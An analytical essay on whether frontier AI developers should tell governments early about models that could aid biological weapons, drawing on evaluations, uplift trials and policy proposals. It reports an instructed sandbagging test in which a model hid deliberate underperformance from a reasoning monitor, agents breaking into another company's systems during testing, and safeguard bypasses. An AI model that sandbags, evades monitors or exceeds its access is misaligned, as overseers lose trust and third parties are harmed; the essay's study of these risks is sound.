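# AI that could help make biological weapons or cause civilisational collapse: the case for telling governments early

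## What does it mean for a government to see an AI capability early?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models by training a very large program on text and other data. The models can write software, explain a virology paper and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Some of these skills are dangerous if misused. A model that can find the mistake in a student's laboratory work might also be able to find one in the work of someone trying to make a biological weapon.

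A government sees an AI capability early when it learns what a model can do before the model's public release, either because the developer tells officials or because officials test the model themselves. The developer normally learns first, because it runs the first tests. How early a government could learn depends on when someone first discovers the capability and who knows about it at each point after that.

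### From plan to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, left an unusually full paper trail, so it can serve as the main example.

A developer knows a good deal about a model before training starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a company could share at the planning stage: the expected dates of training, the amount of computation, whether the data include biological sequences, and how capable the company expects the model to be. He argues that companies already have this information, so sharing it would take little effort. Until shortly before he wrote, a government would have first heard of a new model from the company's announcement. The plan is only a forecast, though, and Belfield grants that training runs produce surprises.

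During training, the company saves intermediate versions of the model and can test what they are able to do. Developers compare the results of these tests, called capability evaluations, with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve specify when or how often evaluations must happen, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

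On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the higher of the two levels in its safety framework, for cyberattack skills, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI chose to make this public immediately, and Axios reported it the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public therefore had almost four weeks' warning about Astra's hacking ability before the model's release on 3 September. OpenAI published the biology results on the day of release, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. A few outsiders knew more before then. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, had tested the model's biology capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body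 for testing frontier models, had tested how well people could monitor its reasoning.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff were already using Astra, which OpenAI wrote at launch had reached them weeks earlier. The use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without a release, is called internal deployment. Outside testing does not always come first. In a 2025 survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, one company said external safety tests had finished before broad internal deployment, another said they had finished after it, and a third said only some had come before it.

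Internal use can also do harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not publicly named and has since deactivated, played a key role, and that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Because OpenAI found out late and never released the model, the case fits poorly with the simple picture in which the developer knows first and the public finds out at release.

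More such models may exist. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for a November report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Business Today's summary of her findings, *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far more capable than the public ones. The accounts are anonymous and come without published measurements, so they are better evidence that staff are worried than that the models have any particular ability. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

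Many models then go through a limited release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in April 2026 to find and repair flaws in their software, and later added about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Astra's limited release was much shorter. A restricted set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). After that, any subscriber could start finding out what the model does.

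### Ability and safeguards

Subscribers use a model with safeguards: training that makes it refuse certain requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, checks on who may use it, and security against theft. A refusal reveals little about what the model could do without these safeguards, so developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusal training.

In one biology test, OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. It set the threshold at 80%, the score of a consensus of experts. Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That is an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong. The two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so whether a government worries could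 depend on which one it receives.

The lower number describes the product as sold. An agency concerned with weapons also needs the higher one, because safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one attempt in twelve. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms in under 12 hours of testing on each, MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Users can remove the safeguards entirely from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

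### Why the tests use stand-ins

It would be irresponsible to test whether a model helps people build a biological weapon by having them build one, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are harmless but seem to need the same skill. They choose these tasks based on a guess about what stops people now. OpenAI supposes that a beginner's main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, the kind that published papers leave out, so it tests whether a model can troubleshoot ordinary experiments. On one set of 322 virology questions, 36 human experts averaged 22%, while Astra scored 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. Astra passed the company's thresholds on three of four such tests.

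The more advanced danger is an expert who designs something new. To test for it, OpenAI had Astra predict the results of real but unpublished experiments on subjects that pose little or no danger, such as viruses that infect only bacteria. Astra fell short on all four tests. OpenAI therefore rated it "High" in biology, the lower of its two levels, and kept the safeguards that go with that rating.

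Such a verdict depends on judgement, because the tests are only proxies for making a weapon, and OpenAI says the pass marks were difficult to set. For the three newest tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The High rating is a precaution, and studies of people working in real laboratories might overturn it. The score could also be too low. Better prompting or more time might bring out abilities that the testers missed, or a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers. Astra was following instructions, so the result is evidence of what it can do rather than what it tends to do. An early notice would therefore give the government an estimate from people who can be wrong about their own model.

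### Notice, access and approval

Governments can be involved to three different degrees, and arguments about early visibility go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Notice means that the developer tells the government. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in cyberattack and defence, including officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. This is the company's own account, given to Platformer for *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but it was unclear whether anyone had accepted. Without such a test, officials had to rely on what Anthropic told them about the model.

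Access means that officials can test the model. UK AISI had access to Astra only briefly, and could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps. Companies can also withhold access. Three weeks after Astra's release, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. By 1 December, the institute was publishing results on a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law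 firm Taft.

If a release needs approval, the government can forbid it. The nearest American example is a directive that came after release. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had switched off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that Anthropic had received an export-control directive to suspend access by foreign nationals.

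In practice these categories overlap. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that, two weeks after that directive, OpenAI agreed to give the US government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models following worries at the White House. A preview is formally a kind of access, but a company that has just watched a rival take its models offline may find the request hard to refuse. Notice is the least demanding requirement for a developer, and a good argument for it doesn't by itself justify a veto.

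Whether to tell an agency or everyone is a separate choice. A private notice can include details that would help an attacker if published. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, and it showed its detailed biological threat scenarios only to a few trusted outsiders. Belfield suggests a similar split for security, in which the public would learn whether the protection is adequate and the home government would learn what it consists of.

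When the information stays private, nobody outside the agency can check what the agency did with it. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The same month, the US government declined to give a nonprofit key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, which the nonprofit had sued to obtain, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

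### The two abilities at issue

The first ability is help with biological weapons. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost none. METR quotes two thresholds from OpenAI. At the High level, a model gives meaningful help to a novice with some technical background who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat, which would increase the number of people who could cause a known kind of disaster. At the Critical level, a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without a person. The result could be a novel agent, a pathogen or toxin that does not exist in nature or that someone has made markedly more dangerous, and existing vaccines and detection systems might not work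 against it.

The second ability is causing civilisational collapse, meaning the loss of the institutions and infrastructure that sustain large societies, across much of the world and for years. This is far worse than what people ordinarily call a catastrophe. OpenAI planned its cyber safeguards for Astra around three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Any of these would be terrible, but a society could recover from most versions of them. None of the twelve company policies that METR compared lists collapse as a separate category. A severe enough pandemic might cause collapse, so the two abilities overlap, but only the first has thresholds and test scores.

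A duty to report would have to name the abilities it covers. Which abilities, if any, are dangerous enough that a developer should have to tell a government about them before release?

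## Why would an ability to help make biological weapons justify early notice?

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a version of the argument for telling governments early, although they thought no model then on the market posed a severe risk to public safety. Their first example of an ability that would pose such a risk was letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons. They feared that a developer might build a model with this ability without noticing, that users would get round its safeguards, and that the ability would spread quickly to other groups. They concluded that regulators would need to see into development through disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers.

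The full argument for notice at the moment of discovery has six premises:

1. The harm could exceed anything the developer could ever compensate.
2. The developer learns of the ability before anyone else.
3. The danger begins before release, because outsiders can steal a model, insiders can leak it, and staff already use it.
4. Some defences belong only to governments, and they take longer to prepare than a company takes to release a model.
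5. Rival companies and open-weight models soon reach the same ability.
6. Notice costs little beside the harm.

Some of these are much better supported than others.

### The harm, and who knows about it

Covid-19 gives a sense of how large the harm could be. Jimmy Rosen, who runs an initiative for antiviral drugs, puts its cost to the world economy at more than $16 trillion. His estimate appears in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), a press release from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the world's readiness for pandemics. No AI company could pay for a loss of that size, and no payment would bring back the dead. Because a company can lose at most everything it owns, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to guard against losses many times larger.

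But a pandemic is close to the worst case. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. An attack carried out with a model's help could easily be of that kind. And the fact that a harm can't be compensated only shows that the developer shouldn't decide alone how much care to take. That supports compulsory insurance or strict security rules just as well as it supports early notice.

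The developer is usually the first to know that a model has this ability. SecureBio, a small nonprofit, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off, and found that they scored higher than every human expert on its knowledge tests. OpenAI released the model on 23 April, so it and SecureBio had this evidence at least two weeks before anyone else.

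Sometimes, though, the developer doesn't know what its model can do. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that users keep finding abilities after release. Users discovered, for example, that models solve harder problems when asked to reason step by step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. Outsiders may also find flaws in the safeguards. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that in June 2026 another company found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and alerted US officials, who then issued the directive that took the model offline.

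Even after careful testing, a developer may have only a suspicion to report. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help ordinary people obtain and use biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, took this as the warning such tests are meant to give. He conceded that Anthropic might be wrong about the risk, since few people want to commit such an attack and laboratory materials might be harder to get than the tests assume. Most early notices would probably be this uncertain, and an agency would have to decide how to respond to a risk that the developer could not rule out.

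The third premise is that the danger begins before release. Anderljung and colleagues note that thieves can take a model before the company deploys it. Their evidence is the general history of cybersecurity, in which states and lone criminals have broken into comparably valuable files, but they cite no theft of a frontier model. The closest case they list is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted copies on several websites. The leak shows how quickly a model can spread, but it happened after Meta had given the model to outsiders.

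Before an AI model is released, the biological danger comes mostly from theft. Internal use is less worrying in biology than in hacking. An AI agent can attack another company's computers directly, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but a biological weapon also needs a person with a laboratory, materials and a motive. A company has few employees and knows who they are. Developers treat theft and leaks as real risks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law, would require companies to protect unreleased models against both hackers and their own staff.

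### Slow defences and fast followers

A government can do things about a biological threat that a software company can't. OpenAI's proposal lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological weapons, secure computers and the ability to coordinate with other countries. Some of the work is also slow. Even the record-setting Covid-19 vaccines took 326 days to reach the public. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, plans in *The 100 Days Mission* to cut this to 100 days from the identification of a new threat. IPPS reported in January 2026 that the target was still out of reach in many areas and that investment in countermeasures was falling.

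AI companies move faster than that. According to release dates compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The longest gap was eight weeks. A government that began a 100-day project on the day of one release could expect at least one newer model before the project ended.

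Vaccines are a seriously flawed example here, because CEPI's timeline for making one starts when someone identifies the pathogen. A notice that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon doesn't name a pathogen, and nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown one. The agency can start preparations that would help against many threats, or against the known ones that the tests suggest are now easier to make. Some defences are also outside the government's control. Anderljung and colleagues want DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and an agency that kept its warning secret from those manufacturers would get little help from them.

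The fifth premise concerns other developers' models. Adler's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight model roughly matched, in January 2025, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. The United States had little influence over DeepSeek.

Epoch AI measured this lag in May 2026 and found that it averaged four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and calculated how long it had been since the best model of any kind was no better, as scored on a composite of many benchmarks. This method favoured the open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated re-estimates of the scores. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. They had previously found a lag of three months for 2023 to late 2025.

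These figures are for general ability, and biology may differ. The nearest evidence comes from tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. They put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks. The figures for hacking are firmer. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, shorter than the six to ten months it found for earlier open models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October.

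The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

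A developer's safeguards may be good enough for its own model, but they can't stop people from using an open-weight model that later gains the same ability. Early notice therefore serves as a forecast of what many people will soon be able to do. But if open-weight models follow the leading ones at a regular interval, a government could learn most of what it needs from the public announcement and estimate from that date when the ability will spread. Early notice would then add only the time between the developer's discovery of the ability and the model's release.

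### What notice costs, and when it is worth it

Writing a notice takes little work, since the developer already has the test results. The larger drawbacks come from what officials do next. Sexton argues that the Fable 5 directive followed a single report rather than a systematic finding that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals, and that officials lifted it without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe. A company that expects this treatment will think that giving notice invites officials to shut down its product, and might test less so that it has less to report. The sixth premise therefore holds for writing the notice, but is doubtful when the consequences are included.

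One inequality combines the premises. Early notice is worthwhile when

p × s × L > C

Here p is the probability that the newly found ability contributes to a catastrophe if no one outside the company acts before release, and L is the loss from that catastrophe. s is the share of that loss the government prevents by learning early rather than when it otherwise would have. C is the total harm from giving notice, including the paperwork, the damage if the information leaks, and any unjustified delay or ban.

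Suppose, for illustration, that L is the $16 trillion that Rosen gives for Covid-19, that early action prevents 1% of it, and that the probability is 1 in 10,000. The left side is then $16 million, which easily covers a written report and is slightly more than the $15 million that Sexton gives as CAISI's budget. If the probability is one in a million, the left side falls to $160,000. That still covers the report, but not the cost of holding back a major product for a month. The rule can therefore justify notice without justifying a veto in the same case.

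Studies of uplift give some evidence about the probability p, but nobody knows what it is. The loss is so large that multiplying it by even a tiny guess at p gives a large expected loss. A critic can therefore fairly demand some evidence that p isn't negligible before any duty to give notice applies. This is a reason to require notice only when a model reaches a capability threshold, rather than for every new model.

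The term s deserves the most attention. If the agency has no plan and nothing to prepare, s is zero, and the calculation gives no benefit however large the loss. If the notice leaks and an attacker learns from it which model to steal, s could be negative. Speed can matter a great deal in a pandemic. Modellers at Imperial College London, in research that CEPI commissioned, estimated that Covid-19 vaccines within 100 days of the release of the virus's genome would have averted 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. A few weeks' warning about an unnamed threat would be worth far less, because that estimate concerns a known virus and vaccines that arrive more than seven months sooner than the real ones did.

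### A worked example

The dates in this example are illustrative. A developer finds the ability in a model on day 0 and releases the model on day 90. An open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release, on about day 210, in line with Epoch AI's May estimate. One of the government's defences takes 100 days to prepare, which is CEPI's target for a vaccine. Another takes 326 days, as the Covid-19 vaccines did.

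| | Notice at discovery (day 0) | Notice at release (day 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before release | 90 days | none |
| Warning before the open-weight equivalent | 210 days | 120 days |
| 100-day defence ready | day 100, 110 days before the open-weight model | day 190, 20 days before it |
| 326-day defence ready | day 326, 116 days after the open-weight model | day 416, 206 days after it |

On these numbers, a government that learns at release can finish the 100-day defence before anyone can download an equivalent model, but with only 20 days to spare. If the open-weight lag were three months, as in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, that government would finish 10 days too late, while one that had learned at discovery would finish with 80 days to spare. With a six-month lag, both would finish comfortably. Early notice gives a government 90 extra days in every case, but it determines whether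 the defence is ready in time only when the deadline falls between the two finishing dates. With the slower defence, neither government is ready in time, though the one with early notice is exposed for three months less.

The release date also matters, because the first model's safeguards may fail. In this example, a defence that takes 100 days to prepare is ready 10 days after release with early notice, and 100 days after release without it.

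The 90 days are a fairly generous assumption. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 began three weeks before its release, and OpenAI announced its concern about Astra's hacking ability less than four weeks before releasing the model. Unless developers find these abilities earlier than the public record shows, telling a government at discovery might gain it three or four weeks. That is enough time to brief people and begin testing, but a small part of the time a vaccine programme takes. A vaccine also needs a known target, so the 100 days in the table are better read as standing for any defence that takes that long and that officials can begin without knowing the pathogen.

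### Why the case is weaker for fraud

Expected losses alone may not justify earlier notice for biology than for other risks, because biology's may be no larger. Suppose a new model makes voice-cloning scams cheaper and this adds $1 billion to fraud losses. The extra fraud is nearly certain, so the expected loss is about $1 billion. The expected loss from the pandemic, using the figures above, is similar at $1.6 billion.

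The difference is how much an early warning prevents. A bank that sees a new kind of scam can change its checks within days, refund the victims and warn other banks. It learns what it needs from the first cases, which don't by themselves cause more. Telling a government about the model three months earlier would have prevented rather little, partly because banks and phone companies control the useful defences.

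By the time a doctor recognises the first cases of a contagious disease, those patients may have infected others, and the most important countermeasure is still months away. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for fraud, but in a pandemic it uses up the time when action would do the most good. Society can also absorb a billion dollars of fraud every year, but it might never recover from some of the losses in a severe pandemic. Comparing average losses leaves out this difference.

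Early notice helps only if officials would act on it. The case for giving it is stronger for biology because early action could prevent more harm. An attack with a toxin that doesn't spread would fall somewhere in between, since it could kill many people but the harm would not grow on its own.

### The bird-flu papers

US officials have faced a similar question of timing before. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health had commissioned and funded the work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, received the manuscripts on 12 October 2011, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (*Scientific American*, May 2012, first published in *Nature*). By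 then both teams had finished their experiments and sent their papers to journals.

After more than five weeks of argument, the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never recommended such a restriction before. In March 2012 it reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. New information had persuaded some members, but the board could also, in practice, now recommend only full publication or none. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that officials still hadn't found a secure way to share the full details only with people who could use them for public health. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said nobody wanted to discuss such issues "at the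 eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

The government could have looked sooner. An expert panel had recommended this type of experiment to the NIH in 2006, and one of its members recalled that worries about misuse hardly came up. In 2007 the NSABB proposed guidelines asking researchers to report such risks at the earliest stage of a project. Scientists resisted the extra burden, and little came of the guidelines.

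On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government released a policy requiring federal agencies to identify and monitor risky projects they fund. This moved the review from the finished paper towards the start of the research. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, objected that the policy didn't require disinterested reviewers.

Later administrations kept revising the rules. A 2024 policy would have put two kinds of risky research under one system of review, but the White House ordered its revision or replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order set a 120-day deadline, but the new policy came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning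 work that gives a pathogen new or stronger harmful properties, and adds independent assessments of other risky projects, as NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains. The policy also sets up a group of agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology, but doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

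The dispute supports early notice because officials who first looked at the finished work had only poor choices left. It also shows that notice achieves little by itself, since the government had the manuscripts for more than five months and still couldn't build a system for sharing them safely. The comparison with AI has limits. The NIH was paying for the bird-flu research and could attach conditions to the money. Frontier models are developed with money from private investors and customers, so a government needs a law or a voluntary agreement to learn about them at the same stage.

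In one passage, the NSABB's report went further than early notice and suggested that scientists might delay communicating a dangerous finding until countermeasures had been developed or tested and were widely available. Anderljung and colleagues make a similar argument about AI models. They think developers should not openly release the weights of potentially dangerous models until doing so is demonstrably safe, and they compare this to software security, where researchers who find a flaw keep it quiet until the company has had time to fix it. But unlike a software flaw, which usually has an owner who can fix it, a new biological ability may have no single fix to wait for.

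### From the argument to a law

People who accept most of these premises still disagree about how far government involvement should go. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would have CAISI test the most capable models before public release, once the agency has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI has an interest in these terms. The proposal would override state laws on the same risks, leaving the company with one set of rules to follow.

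Sexton wants models to need approval before release. A model that failed its review would stay off the market, and CAISI's budget would rise to at least $100 million a year to carry out the reviews. He argues for this partly on grounds of fairness. The White House can already stop a model with an export-control order, and he would rather it used a predictable process based on evidence. He acknowledges that release decisions made inside the executive branch would remain open to political interference, and that government reviews can take years while new models arrive every few months.

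OpenAI and Sexton both ask for more than notice, but neither proposal makes the discovery of a dangerous ability the trigger for involving the government. OpenAI's main test comes just before release. The company concedes that officials may not learn enough from tests tied to release about how abilities develop over time, so it adds periodic assessments by independent experts, who would also look at powerful models in internal use. Its chief concern there is AI that speeds up AI research, rather than biology. Sexton wants oversight throughout development, with the decision made before launch.

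The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, comes closer to a discovery rule. As Sexton describes it, a private auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model even during development. The 72 hours start only when an auditor judges a catastrophe to be imminent. A developer could find that its model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, keep the model behind good safeguards, and reasonably say that no catastrophe is imminent.

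## Can AI help people make or design biological weapons?

The case for telling governments early depends on the chance that a new AI ability contributes to a biological catastrophe. Nobody has measured that chance, but researchers have measured something close to it: uplift, or how much AI improves people's ability to do the relevant work. OpenAI's two thresholds correspond to two claims that need separate evidence. One is that a model can help novices make known biological agents, and the other is that it can help experts design novel ones.

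The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers the most immediate risk of misuse to be that AI could help people with less expertise. Researchers have also studied this risk the most, partly because it is fairly easy to recruit people who have never worked in a laboratory and see what they can do.

### Novices at a computer

The early results were reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the research, describes two of them. OpenAI gave 100 people questions about creating biological threats and found that GPT-4 made them at most slightly more accurate than the internet alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. The think tank RAND had teams play the part of attackers and found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with a language model and those of teams without one.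 Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on some written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Respondents must pick out every correct statement from a list, which helps explain why even specialists score badly. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. Models have kept improving, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 56% on what looks like the same test.

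The test is worrying because it covers practical knowledge that people normally pick up by working beside someone experienced. But it measures how well a model answers questions written by experts. A novice using the model would have to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and recognise a bad answer.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

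Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. I would be cautious about this comparison because the novices may have had more time. The experts got 15 to 30 minutes a question.

 Most of the novices (89.6%) also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have, so the benefit could grow with practice, even if the models stay the same.

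Companies have run similar trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found that the model gave notable help in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which was one reason for its extra protections. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, gives an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. These figures are simple ratios, not tested for statistical significance.

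### Novices in a laboratory

Someone with a good written plan may still be unable to carry out the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with the physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of recreating a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. They received safety training but no technical instruction.

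The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, this is no evidence that AI made people worse, since two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

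The small numbers also make the trial a weak test of whether AI helped. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

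There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further through the tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate points the researchers tracked. On one of the basic skills, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. This could matter outside the trial, where someone making slow progress can continue past eight weeks.

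Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn a manual skill better by watching it than by reading a description. The models also often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact analysis, and novices were ill-equipped to notice.

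### What the trial says about newer models

The trial gives a baseline for mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Some of the problems they found will probably shrink, because newer models make fewer factual mistakes and users are learning how to question them. Forty per cent of participants with access to AI never gave a model a picture of their work, so they missed help that was already available.

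Other findings give reason to doubt that a better model would have changed the result. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could check this. If the main obstacle was poor manual skill or poor judgement about what healthy cells look like, a model that scores higher on virology tests may not remove it.

Only another laboratory trial would settle this, and such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time companies had replaced most of the models they tested. One of the people who ran the trial writes in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that rigorous long studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and proposes running one about every six months. The author adds that nobody yet knows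 whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

This limits what an early notice could contain. A developer that gets a worrying test result three weeks before release has no time for an eight-week trial. It can report scores on written questions and proxy tasks, along with the most recent laboratory trial of another developer's older model. The agency will then have to judge how well that evidence applies to the new model.

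Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller study, from late 2026, of the kind companies have time to run. Novices planned, on paper, how to recreate a virus that could serve as a weapon. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company says the results were not statistically significant. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

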